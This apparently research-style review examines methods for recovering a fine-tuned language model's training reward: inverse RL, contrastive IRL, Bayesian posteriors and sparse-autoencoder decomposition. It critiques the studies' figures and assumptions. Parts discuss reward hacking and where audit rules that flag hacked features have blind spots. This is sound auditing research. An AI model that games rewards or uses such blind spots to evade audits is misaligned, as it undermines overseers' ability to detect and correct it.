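In the first experiment, a toy one, Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, completed short sentences with an adjective that described someone or something. The training reward was about +0.5 for an adjective on a non-toxic list, −0.5 for one on a toxic list and 0 for any other word, plus random noise. On 500 sentences, half of them toxic, the reconstructed reward had a recall of 0.90, meaning that it identified 90% of the target class, and a precision of 0.75, meaning that 75% of the sentences it assigned to that class belonged there. Kendall's tau, which measures the agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.40.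 Noise in the training reward made a tau of 1 unattainable.

For the main experiments, the team trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters against a toxicity classifier. They then tested the reconstructed rewards on 500 online comments that people had labelled, again half of them toxic. They report accuracies of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, but the error rates in their appendix imply about 75% and 85%. According to those rates, the smaller model's reward correctly classifies 99.2% of the non-toxic comments but only half of the toxic ones, while the larger model's reward correctly classifies 74.0% of the non-toxic comments and 95.2% of the toxic ones.

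All these accuracies are measured against human labels, but the aim was to recover the training reward. The appendix reports that the larger model's reconstructed reward agreed with the training reward on only 72.0% of the comments. The reconstruction was right and the training reward wrong on 14.6% of comments, and the reverse was true on the remaining 13.4%, which gives the training reward an accuracy of about 83%. Two classifiers with accuracies of 85% and 83% would agree about 73% of the time if their errors were independent. So the reconstruction captured toxicity as people label it, but almost nothing about the training reward's particular errors, which would matter most to an auditor looking for reward hacking.

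### How much the choice of pairs built in

The pairs explain much of this. Joselowitz and colleagues matched non-toxic responses from the fine-tuned model with toxic ones from the base model. In the main experiment, each training round drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500. Choosing such pairs requires already knowing that the fine-tuning was about toxicity. An ordinary classifier trained to label the same sentences "toxic" or "non-toxic" would probably have learned much the same thing.

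In the toy experiment, we can see what this selection hid, because the paper counts the adjectives each model produced in 500 completions.

| Adjective | Before training on the reward | After |
|---|---|---|
| On the toxic list | 151 | 0 |
| On the non-toxic list | 217 | 499 |
| On neither list, mostly made-up words | 132 | 1 |

The fine-tuned model stopped using made-up words almost as completely as toxic ones, as expected, since made-up words received no reward. It also used a smaller vocabulary, with 31 different non-toxic adjectives instead of 50. Random samples from the two models would have shown both changes, but pairs that always match a toxic word with a non-toxic one don't show the loss of made-up words and show little of the smaller vocabulary.

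The models' outputs did matter to some extent. In another set of runs, RLHF hardly changed the toxicity of the responses, which left little for any method to find, and the reconstruction failed as well. The reconstructed reward for the 70-million-parameter model labelled every test comment non-toxic.

Two later projects build on this kind of reconstruction. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the pairs that a reconstructed reward ranks incorrectly. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a distribution over plausible rewards instead of a single reward.

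### Picking out the fine-tuned model's response

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a loss that does have a link to the theory, and they do not sort the responses by topic first. They call the method contrastive IRL. For each prompt, they draw one response from the fine-tuned model and $K$ responses from the base model, with $K$ usually 4. A scoring network gives each response a number $R$, and a softmax turns the numbers into guesses about which response came from the fine-tuned model:

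$$P(\text{response } i \text{ is the fine-tuned one})=\frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct guess. The network is separate from both language models and has about 98 million parameters.

To see what the network learns, imagine an observer who knows both models' probabilities and makes the best possible guess. If response $i$ is the fine-tuned one, the probability of drawing this set of responses is

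$$\pi_{\text{ft}}(y_i)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_{\text{base}}(y_j)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_i)}\prod_{j}\pi_{\text{base}}(y_j)$$

The product on the right now runs over every response in the set, so it is the same whichever one is the odd one out. It cancels when the observer compares the possibilities, and only the ratios remain:

$$P(i)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y_i)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y_i)}{\sum_j \pi_{\text{ft}}(y_j)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y_j)}$$

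If the fine-tuned model is the KL-penalised optimum, each ratio equals $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$. The normaliser $Z(x)$ then cancels too, as it does in DPO.

The network's predictions match the ideal observer's if and only if each score equals the log-ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. With enough data and a flexible enough network, contrastive IRL therefore estimates the implicit reward divided by β without access to the models' probabilities.

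In the example with responses A, B and C, the base model gave A a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.1, while the fine-tuned model gave them 0.2785 and 0.3430. Suppose $K$ is 1 and the two responses are A and C. The probability that the fine-tuned model wrote C and the base model wrote A is 0.3430 × 0.6 = 0.206, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2785 × 0.1 = 0.028. The first is 7.4 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, which is the difference between the rewards of C and A. When $K$ is 1, the loss is the usual one for training a reward model on preference pairs, with the fine-tuned model's response always treated as the preferred one.

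This mathematics predates its use on rewards. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, proved that a ranking loss of this form recovers the correct conditional distribution for any $K$, even if the normaliser varies with the input. A loss that judges each response separately, as real or fake, has that guarantee only if the score can absorb the normaliser. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that the ranking loss determines the ratio up to a factor that can vary with the context. They remove the factor by mixing in sets where no response comes from the distribution of interest. That correction would help an interpreter little, because even the exact log-ratio it gives lacks the training reward's offset for each prompt.

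Finite samples are a more serious problem. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that estimating a ratio by classification usually works when the KL divergence between the two distributions is below about 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Above that, the estimates are often badly wrong, and even an exponential increase in samples reduces the error only linearly. Beigi and colleagues report a KL of 0.046 between their base and fine-tuned models. This is presumably an average per token, because a KL of 0.046 between whole responses would be too small to explain why the base model won only 18.2% of its comparisons with the fine-tuned one. At 0.046 per token, a 500-token response would reach about 23 nats. For long responses, the network may then be able to identify nearly every fine-tuned response from a few obvious cues, and learning the subtler differences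 as well would hardly reduce the loss.

### Agreement with five known rewards

To test the method, Beigi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B model with each of five published reward models in turn. They fitted the scoring network to about 50,000 sets of responses and compared the reconstructed reward with the one they had used for fine-tuning. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

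| Training reward | Spearman correlation | Same order for a pair | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The Spearman correlation compares the two rankings of the responses. The paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration, but in these results only Ultra-RM reaches 0.89. ArmoRM, which combines several objectives into one score, comes last on every measure. This is only one case, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to apply the method to models trained on a mix of signals.

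The results in the last column are surprisingly good, because the top tenths of two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.9 would overlap by only about two thirds. Either the rewards agree far better on the best responses than on the rest, or the scores have an unusual distribution. The distinction matters because Beigi and colleagues rely on this column to argue that the reconstruction is accurate where reward hacking happens.

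The correlation rises from 0.79 with 5,000 sets to 0.89 with 50,000, but is still 0.89 with 100,000. Doubling the network from 98 to 210 million parameters does not change it, and raising $K$ from 4 to 16 adds 0.01 but makes training take nearly four times as long. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the correlation is limited by how much can be learned about the reward from the models' behaviour. PPO may also have stopped short of the KL-penalised optimum, in which case even a perfect estimate of the log-ratio would not match the training reward.

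A simple comparison could separate these explanations. Beigi and colleagues had both models, so they could have computed each response's log-ratio directly and correlated it with the training reward, but neither the paper nor its appendices include this comparison. A correlation of 0.95 would have shown that the scoring network loses information. If the correlation had been only 0.7, the network would be doing something useful, perhaps averaging out noise that varies from response to response. Without this comparison, the results support contrastive IRL for an analyst who can only sample from the models, but give no reason to expect it to correlate better than the plain log-ratio for an analyst who has the weights. Beigi and colleagues also use the scoring network for another purpose, decomposing its activations into readable features.

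### Training a new model on the reconstructed reward

A reward can score existing responses accurately and still be bad to train on. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with a simulated running robot in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned a reward from comparisons between runs while an agent trained on it, then froze the reward and trained a new agent from scratch. More training between rounds of data collection made the first agent run better but the new agent do worse. They attribute this to the comparisons coming to consist mostly of good runs, which left the reward little basis for scoring an untrained agent's attempts.

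Joselowitz and colleagues retrained their Pythia models on the reconstructed rewards. With the smaller model, the probability of toxic text on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original training reward. With the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original reward. The close match for the larger model shows little, because the original training had barely reduced toxicity.

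Beigi and colleagues also trained the base model on the reconstructed reward, using the same PPO settings as before. They compared the result with two other ways of copying the fine-tuned model: supervised fine-tuning on its responses, and DPO with its responses marked as better than the base model's. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against the original fine-tuned model's.

| Model | KL from the fine-tuned model | Training reward | Win rate |
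|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original fine-tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

Beigi and colleagues call the reconstructed reward functionally equivalent to the original. The KL of 0.024 is small partly because the base model started only 0.046 away, so retraining closed about half the distance. The reward results are more favourable, with the retrained model making 94% of the original improvement. A win rate near 50% means that GPT-4 had no overall preference, but the two models could still write quite differently.

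The KL figures are somewhat puzzling. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's responses should bring a model closer to that model, but here the KL hardly changed while the win rate doubled. The appendix also gives the same KL as 0.21 in one place and 0.021 in another. I would put more weight on the rewards and win rates.

DPO did slightly better on every measure, as Beigi and colleagues expected, because it adjusts the language model directly. The 1.5-point gap in win rate is smaller than the margins of about two points in their other retraining results. DPO also fits log-ratios that separate the same two sets of responses, so the comparison is between two estimates of the same quantity, one stored in a language model and the other in a separate scorer.

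Beigi and colleagues drop β partway through their derivation, which changes the scale of the reconstructed reward. This doesn't affect rankings, but it matters for retraining. Contrastive IRL estimates the reward divided by β, so a new training run has the fine-tuned model as its optimum only if its KL coefficient is 1. With a coefficient of 0.1, the optimum would multiply each base probability by the tenth power of the ratio of fine-tuned to base probability, instead of by the ratio itself. Unless the original coefficient was near 1, something else must have compensated, perhaps an adaptive coefficient like the one they describe for their later PPO runs.

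Even if retraining with the recovered reward gave a perfect result, that reward could still differ from the true one. In one of the small grid environments in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a learned reward gave values quite unlike the true ones, yet agents trained on either reward earned almost identical returns. But in a new environment containing an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would have sent the agent towards that object. Such a difference is least likely to show when retraining starts from the same base model and uses similar prompts.

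*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes harder versions of this test, retraining with new random seeds and for longer than the original run in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The corrected rewards remained effective, although the paper still recommends training for the same number of steps as the original run. For language models, a comparable test would be to train a different base model on the reconstructed reward, or to continue training well past the point where the original run stopped.

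### Knowing the form of the answer in advance

Both groups knew in advance that the model had been trained on a single scalar reward, with a KL penalty limiting how far it moved from the base model. Their results are evidence that reconstruction can work under those conditions. An auditor of a released model does not know whether the conditions hold, and she could not infer it from a good fit, because the same procedure returns a score for any two models.

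Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, come closer to realistic training by using a reward that is a weighted sum of three criteria, each scored by a language model. Their method proposes objectives in plain language and fits weights to them. Models retrained on the result received over 90% of the original model's reward, though that percentage doesn't account for how much the base model already got. The results were weaker in a study where people picked which of four responses most resembled the original model's. They chose the retrained model's response 35.6% of the time and the base model's 20.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

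Their method also uses checkpoints saved throughout training and the reward's scores, which an outside auditor lacks. When Chen and colleagues restricted it to the base and final models, the retrained models often did worse. In a case study with a reward model for helpfulness, the restricted version found a harmful side effect, such as more willingness to discuss illegal acts, in one of four trials, compared with three of four for the full version. Four trials are very few, but the result is relevant because log-ratios and contrastive IRL always use only the base and final models.

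Beigi and colleagues compare each reconstruction only with its own training reward, which makes their correlations hard to judge. All five of their reward models score chatbot responses, so the models presumably agree with one another to some extent. If HelpSteer2 and Ultra-RM had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, a reconstruction could reach 0.8 by learning what such reward models generally score highly, without learning anything specific to the one used in training. Comparing each reconstruction with the other four rewards as well would require no new training and would show whether the method can identify which of the five a model was trained on.

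## Controlled tests: measuring how uncertain the recovered reward is

Suppose a fine-tuned model swears less and insults people less than its base model. A reward that penalises insults and one that penalises swear words may rank nearly all the sampled responses the same way, because most of the toxic ones contain both. The two rewards would rank a friendly message with a swear word in it and a politely worded insult differently. A method that returns only one of these rewards, or a mixture of them, doesn't show the auditor that another reward fits just as well.

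Bayesian IRL returns a distribution over rewards instead. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how plausible she considers each reward before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observed behaviour to give a posterior, in which rewards that explain the behaviour better have more probability. If plausible rewards give a response very different scores, she knows not to trust any single one. She can also collect more data where these differences matter, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Exact posteriors are hard to compute, and researchers long applied the method mainly to small problems such as grid worlds. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used an approximate version to train language models on human feedback.

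### Fitting a distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues applied the idea to auditing in *The Alignment Auditor*. They fine-tuned six models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters against a toxicity classifier, and later added an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Before fine-tuning, the original six wrote toxic text 12% to 26% of the time on high-risk prompts. Afterwards, most did so 2% of the time or less. For each prompt, the team collected one response of about 20 tokens from the base model and one from the fine-tuned model.

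The reward is a weighted sum of features of the response:

$$R_\theta(y)=\theta^\top\phi(y)$$

The features $\phi(y)$ are the language model's activations, averaged over the text. They stay fixed, and only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. This formula does not include the prompt, so the reward cannot directly measure whether a response is relevant.

The prior gives every weight the same normal distribution, centred on zero. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, applied as in contrastive IRL with one base response:

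$$P(y_{\text{ft}}\text{ preferred to }y_{\text{base}})=\sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top[\phi(y_{\text{ft}})-\phi(y_{\text{base}})]\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale. With rich enough features and enough data, the fitted reward would approach the log-ratio. The base model sometimes writes the less toxic response, and the likelihood treats such pairs as noise.

The resulting posterior has no formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it by variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the true posterior. In their family, each weight has an independent normal distribution. They also divide the pairs into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

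The tests use the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix to measure how far the posterior has narrowed. When the weights are independent, the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of their variances, so halving one variance lowers it by 0.69.

A second measure applies to individual predictions. Suppose two rewards are equally plausible, and one gives a 90% chance that a response is the preferred one while the other gives 10%. The average prediction is 50%, as it would be if both rewards gave 50%. In the first case the uncertainty is mostly epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing which reward is right, and more data could reduce it. In the second it is aleatoric, meaning that it would remain even if we knew which reward was right. The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty, and is 0.69 in both cases. Subtracting the average of the two rewards'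 own entropies leaves the epistemic part, which is 0.37 in the first case and zero in the second.

### How far the posterior narrowed

The helpfulness columns below come from another test, which used a published reward model for helpful answers instead of the toxicity classifier. The second row gives the probability that the recovered reward scores a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one.

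| Measure | Toxicity, 1B, one round | Toxicity, 1B, five rounds | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Good text scored above bad | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 | −1285 | −778 | −1184 |

Increasing the number of rounds from one to five also cut the epistemic uncertainty about single texts from 0.127 to 0.068. Bou and colleagues conclude that the sequential updates effectively eliminate the ambiguity in the reward, even though accuracy on pairs did not improve.

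The change in the log-determinant looks large because the log-determinant sums over many weights. The smaller Llama represents each token with 2,048 numbers. If each number is one feature, a fall of 701 means that the typical variance shrank by 29%, and the typical standard deviation by 16%. The larger Llama's lower total does not indicate a narrower posterior, because it has 4,096 numbers per token and its log-determinant per feature is −0.31, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model.

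It is also unclear why five rounds should beat one. If the single round used only a fifth of the pairs, the extra narrowing comes from more data. If it used all of them, exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior in one round or five, as *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) explains for learning in stages. *Streaming Variational Bayes* (2013) adds that each update must be exact, and these are approximate. The difference would then come from the approximation, or from running 3,000 optimisation steps five times instead of once.

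The reported Brier score of 0.053 is hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of 75.2%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened, and that squared gap is at least 0.25 for every wrongly ranked pair. Since 24.8% of pairs were ranked wrongly, the score cannot be below 0.062. The two figures must describe different pairs or different predictions, so the claim that the reward is well calibrated on pairs needs checking.

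Uncertainty about individual texts stayed high, with a total entropy of about 0.57 after the last round. Since little of it was epistemic, Bou and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity in the texts. But features that fail to separate clearly toxic from clearly non-toxic texts would produce the same numbers. The larger model separated toxic from non-toxic text better, which suggests that some of the smaller model's uncertainty came from its features.

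### A narrow posterior around the wrong reward

Bou and colleagues take a steady fall in the log-determinant as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, and treat a rise as a warning of conflicting pairs or a misspecified reward. With their likelihood, however, a rise is impossible once the fit has converged. Setting the derivative of the variational objective to zero gives, for weight $i$,

$$\frac{1}{\text{new variance}_i}=\frac{1}{\text{old variance}_i}+\alpha^2\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}\big[p_n(1-p_n)\big]\,d_{n,i}^2$$

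Here $p_n$ is the predicted probability for pair $n$, $d_{n,i}$ is the difference between the pair's two responses on feature $i$, and the average is over the posterior. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so adding any pair narrows the posterior or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the only feature is whether a response contains a swear word, $\alpha$ is 1, and the prior is very wide. In 100 pairs in which exactly one response swears, the clean response comes from the fine-tuned model 80 times. The estimated penalty for swearing is then 1.39, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. With 10,000 pairs and the same 80% split, the standard deviation falls to 0.025. If fine-tuning had no effect on swearing and the clean response came from each model half the time, the estimate would be zero. Its standard deviation after 100 pairs would be 0.20, smaller than the 0.25 for the 80% split, because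 $p_n(1-p_n)$ is largest when both responses are equally likely to have come from the fine-tuned model, and such pairs reduce the variance most.

In the first case, the penalty of 1.39 would be estimated just as precisely if the developers had penalised insults and ignored swearing, as long as the two usually occurred together. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove more generally that, under suitable conditions, the posterior still concentrates when the true distribution lies outside the set the analyst considers. It does so around the member of that set with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The posterior's width is not even a reliable guide to the error in estimating that member, because posterior variance no longer matches sampling error as it usually does, according to the review *Bernstein – von Mises theorem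 and misspecified models* (2022).

The training reward here was a neural classifier, and a weighted sum of a Llama model's averaged activations may not be able to reproduce it. Bou and colleagues list the linear reward and the fixed features as limitations. Their helpfulness results on the 8-billion-parameter model show why these limitations matter. The log-determinant is almost as low as for toxicity, but the reward separates good texts from bad ones far less well. An auditor who saw only the log-determinants would have trusted the two rewards about equally.

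Changing the features would be a better test. If two encoders both give narrow posteriors but their rewards disagree about new responses, at least one of the posteriors is too confident. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, finds that the choice of encoder matters for rewards learned from human preferences. In its tests, a Bayesian linear reward on fixed features does much better when the features come from a model already tuned to predict rewards than when they come from a general-purpose model.

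### What independent weights conceal

The approximation also hides the kind of ambiguity that the audit is meant to reveal. If the insults and swearing from the earlier example are now two separate features that nearly always occur together, the samples determine the sum of the two penalties well but provide little information about how to divide it. The two weights are therefore strongly negatively correlated in the true posterior, since a larger penalty for one requires a smaller penalty for the other.

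*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) shows that when independent normal distributions are used to approximate a correlated one, the fitted variance of each weight is the reciprocal of the corresponding diagonal entry in the inverse of the true covariance matrix. Neither the fitted variances nor the log-determinant of the fitted covariance matrix can exceed their true values. If both weights have a true variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.95, the fitted variances are 0.0975, so both penalties would appear to the auditor to be known fairly precisely.

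| Quantity | True variance | Variance with independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for insults | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Penalty for swearing | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Sum of the two | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Difference between the two | 3.90 | 0.20 |

The difference determines how the reward scores a polite insult relative to a friendly curse, and the approximation understates the variance of that difference by a factor of twenty. *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (2023) proposes judging an approximation by this worst case, the weighted sum of parameters whose variance it understates most. The measure suits a linear reward because every score is a weighted sum of the reward's parameters.

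The log-determinant might not reveal the problem. Margossian and Saul describe a case with many equally correlated variables in which the approximation shrinks every variance by a constant factor, yet the log-determinant's error per variable goes to zero as the number of variables grows. More generally, *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that when the true components are correlated, an approximation with independent components can match at most one of three common measures of uncertainty.

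A full covariance matrix, like the one the Bayesian linear reward in *RewardUQ* uses, would show these correlations. For 2,048 features it would have about 4.2 million entries, which is small by language model standards.

### Unusual prompts and injected keywords

A posterior may be more useful for flagging individual responses than for certifying the whole reward. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and found that the reward's variance was higher for the resulting responses than for clean ones in 86% to 88% of comparisons. The success rate was 63% to 71% using the average reward alone, and 55% to 58% using the toxicity classifier, which is little better than guessing. Across all responses, the variance had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data, adjusted for the spread of the features and the correlations between them.

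That correlation follows almost directly from the method. For a linear reward with independent weights, the variance of a response's score is

$$\sum_i \text{variance}_i\times\phi_i(y)^2$$

Bou and colleagues standardise the features to average zero over the training data. The formula is then a squared distance from the average training response, with a weight for each feature. *RewardUQ* uses a similar formula with a full covariance matrix, which it builds only from the differences between paired responses. Swapping the preferred and rejected response in any pair would not change its uncertainty estimates.

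So an auditor can use the variance as a warning that a response is unlike those used to fit the reward. An ordinary outlier detector on the same features might have found the keywords equally well without any reward, but the comparison did not include one. The variance might also miss a shortcut that fine-tuning had taught. If training had rewarded apologies, the fine-tuned model's samples would contain many of them, and the variance for another apology would probably be low. Testing this would require building a shortcut into the training reward and checking whether the audit finds it.

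### Retraining on the average reward

Bou and colleagues then trained the base model on the recovered reward. With the reward from the first round, the 1-billion-parameter Llama learned to avoid toxic words by writing almost nothing coherent, and one of its complete responses was "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, the responses were mostly fluent, and over five runs toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier.

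The paper attributes the improvement to the narrower posterior. But PPO used only the posterior's average reward, not its variances. The later averages were fitted to two to five times as many pairs, with more optimisation steps, which could be enough to explain the improvement. The natural comparison would have been a single reward fitted to all the pairs in the ordinary way. If training on it had also avoided the incoherent responses, the posterior would have contributed nothing to this result.

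The posterior also did not clearly show in advance that the first round's reward was inadequate, since no particular value of the log-determinant marks a reward as safe to train on. The problem became apparent in the retrained model's output. The retraining covered only toxicity, so the less accurate helpfulness rewards have not been tested this way.

### Giving difficult pairs more weight

Failure-aware IRL, which some of the same researchers introduced in October 2025, is meant to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on difficult pairs. A pair counts as a failure if the current reward ranks it incorrectly or gives its two responses nearly equal scores. In the max-margin version, the reward must separate the responses in these pairs by a wider margin than in the rest. The version based on the Bradley–Terry loss penalizes errors on them more heavily. The extra penalty starts with a weight of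 10 and decays during training. One variant uses known toxicity labels to identify failures. Another uses only the reward's own scores, and the share of pairs it counts as failures falls from 20% to zero over 100 rounds.

The researchers tested the method on small models they had fine-tuned to be less toxic, with 20,000 pairs for each model. The results below are for Pythia-410M and the Bradley–Terry loss. F1 combines precision and recall. The last column gives the distance between the recovered and training rewards, ignoring differences in scale and offset. This distance ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.

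| Method | F1 | Toxic and non-toxic text ordered correctly | Distance from training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with known labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from the reward's own scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The variant that an auditor could use without labels is the best classifier, but its reward is further from the training reward than plain IRL's. The max-margin version shows the same pattern, with the distance rising from 0.686 to 0.850. Only the variant with known labels came closer to the training reward than plain IRL. The researchers say the label-free variant has the lowest distance, which contradicts their own figures.

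One possible reason is that even a correct reward will misrank some pairs. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the politer response in 80% of pairs of a certain kind. A correct reward that favors politeness will misrank the other 20%. If those pairs get ten times the weight, their combined weight is more than twice that of the rest, which pushes the reward away from the correct value. The penalty decays, which should limit this effect. The researchers acknowledge a related problem, that the method can treat a close preference as an error.

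The failure-aware method does produce a better toxicity detector than plain IRL. On 10,000 human-labelled online comments, it classified 82.5% correctly, compared with 77.0% for plain IRL. Most of the gain came from obscene comments and insults. There was hardly any difference on threats, where only the failure-aware method classified 31 comments correctly and only plain IRL classified another 24 correctly. When the team retrained a 360-million-parameter model on each reward, about 6% of its responses were toxic with the failure-aware reward, 9% with the plain IRL reward and 4% with the original classifier.

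The researchers also prove that giving failures more weight shrinks the set of rewards that fit the data to a given standard. This is because stricter requirements always exclude more rewards. If the extra requirements are wrong, they exclude correct rewards too, so this result has the same weakness as the narrowing posterior.

The gains also depend on which pairs the auditor has. When few pairs combined a toxic base response with a non-toxic fine-tuned one, every method recovered the reward less accurately, and failure-aware IRL sometimes did slightly worse than the plain version. The researchers advise collecting enough of these informative pairs, but choosing them requires knowing what the fine-tuning changed, as it did for the sorted pairs that Joselowitz and colleagues used.

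## Breaking a recovered reward into readable features

A reconstructed reward is a neural network. Even if it matched the training reward exactly, it would give an auditor only a number for each response, and she would still have to find out what raises that number. The linear rewards that Bou and colleagues fitted are no easier to interpret, because each is a weighted sum of thousands of activations whose individual meanings are unknown.

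Beigi and colleagues fit a separate scoring network by contrastive IRL. They chose this over DPO, which copies the fine-tuned model slightly better, because they can split the network's score into contributions from features that people can label. They then look for the features behind reward hacking.

### Turning a score into a sum

For each response, the scoring network computes an activation vector $h$, and its last layer maps it to the score $R=w^\top h+b$. This layer is linear, so if we write $h$ as a sum of vectors, the score is the sum of each vector's contribution plus the constant $b$.

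To get a sum whose terms mean something, Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations. An SAE has a large dictionary of features, each with a fixed direction $d_i$, and rebuilds every activation vector from only a few of them. For each response it computes how active every feature is, keeps the $k$ largest activations $f_i$ and sets the others to zero. The rebuilt vector $\hat h$ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a fixed offset. Applying the last layer to $\hat h$ gives

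$$R\approx\sum_i\omega_i f_i+c,\qquad \omega_i=w^\top d_i$$

The weight $\omega_i$ is the same for every response, and only the activation varies. Activations are never negative, so the sign of the weight determines whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

An ordinary SAE learns to keep $\hat h$ close to $h$, which does not guarantee that the score survives. If $w$ has a length of 10, an error of 0.1 in the direction of $w$ moves the score by 1, while an equally large error at right angles to $w$ doesn't move it at all. Beigi and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss, which penalises errors in the score:

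$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\,(w^\top h-w^\top\hat h)^2$$

A comment on an earlier forum post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, had suggested a similar trade-off for reward models trained on human preferences.

Here is how the sum might look for one response, with three invented features and invented numbers:

| Feature | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a worked example | +0.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
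| Restates the question | +0.8 | 1.5 | +1.2 |
| Insults the reader | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

With a constant of 0.1, the score is 2.3. More than half of it comes from restating the question, which would probably interest an auditor.

She would have to read such a table carefully, because contrastive IRL recovers the reward only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and the features have to represent that constant too. A feature that responds to any prompt about tax could have a large positive weight even if fine-tuning changed nothing about tax answers. Comparing contributions between two responses to the same prompt removes this problem if the feature is equally active on both.

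It is also unclear how much of the score the readable part accounts for. Beigi and colleagues don't report the size of their SAE or its reconstruction error. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library of tools for interpreting reward models that includes the same formula, but Nadaf lists testing whether a small number of features accounts for most of the variation in reward as an experiment still to be run.

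Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the approximation by building the reward model on SAE features from the start. They place an SAE halfway up a Llama model, discard the layers above it, and train a linear layer on the features using preference pairs. The score is exactly a weighted sum of features, so changing one weight affects only the scores of responses on which that feature is active. The same design should work for a recovered reward, because contrastive IRL with one base response per prompt has the same loss as training on preference pairs.

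### Flagging features as reward hacking

To find the features behind reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues start from a set of hacked examples, which are responses that score highly but behave badly. They compute each feature's average contribution $\bar H_i$ on these examples. A high average is not suspicious by itself, since a feature for helpfulness would have one too, so they compare it with the feature's usual contribution:

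$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the contribution over the SAE's training data. A feature is flagged if $\bar H_i$ is positive and $H_i$ is above 2.

To continue the invented example, suppose worked examples usually contribute 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but 1.2 on the hacked examples, so their $H_i$ is 0.6. Restating the question usually contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but 1.1 on the hacked examples. Its $H_i$ is 3, so the rule flags only this feature.

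The rule has two blind spots, one of which is common features. If an on/off feature is on in a share $p$ of ordinary responses, its $H_i$ can't exceed $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, even if it is on in every hacked example. That limit is above 2 only when $p$ is below 20%. If a third of the responses in the SAE's training data contained padding, an on/off padding feature could never trigger the rule. Features whose activation varies in strength can exceed this limit.

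The rule can also miss rewards for leaving something out. Because activations are never negative, only features with positive weights can have a positive average contribution. If a model gained reward by never admitting doubt, the feature for doubt would have a negative weight, so the rule would ignore it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found such a bias in tests of five reward models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. The rule would catch this bias only if the SAE also had a feature for confident wording.

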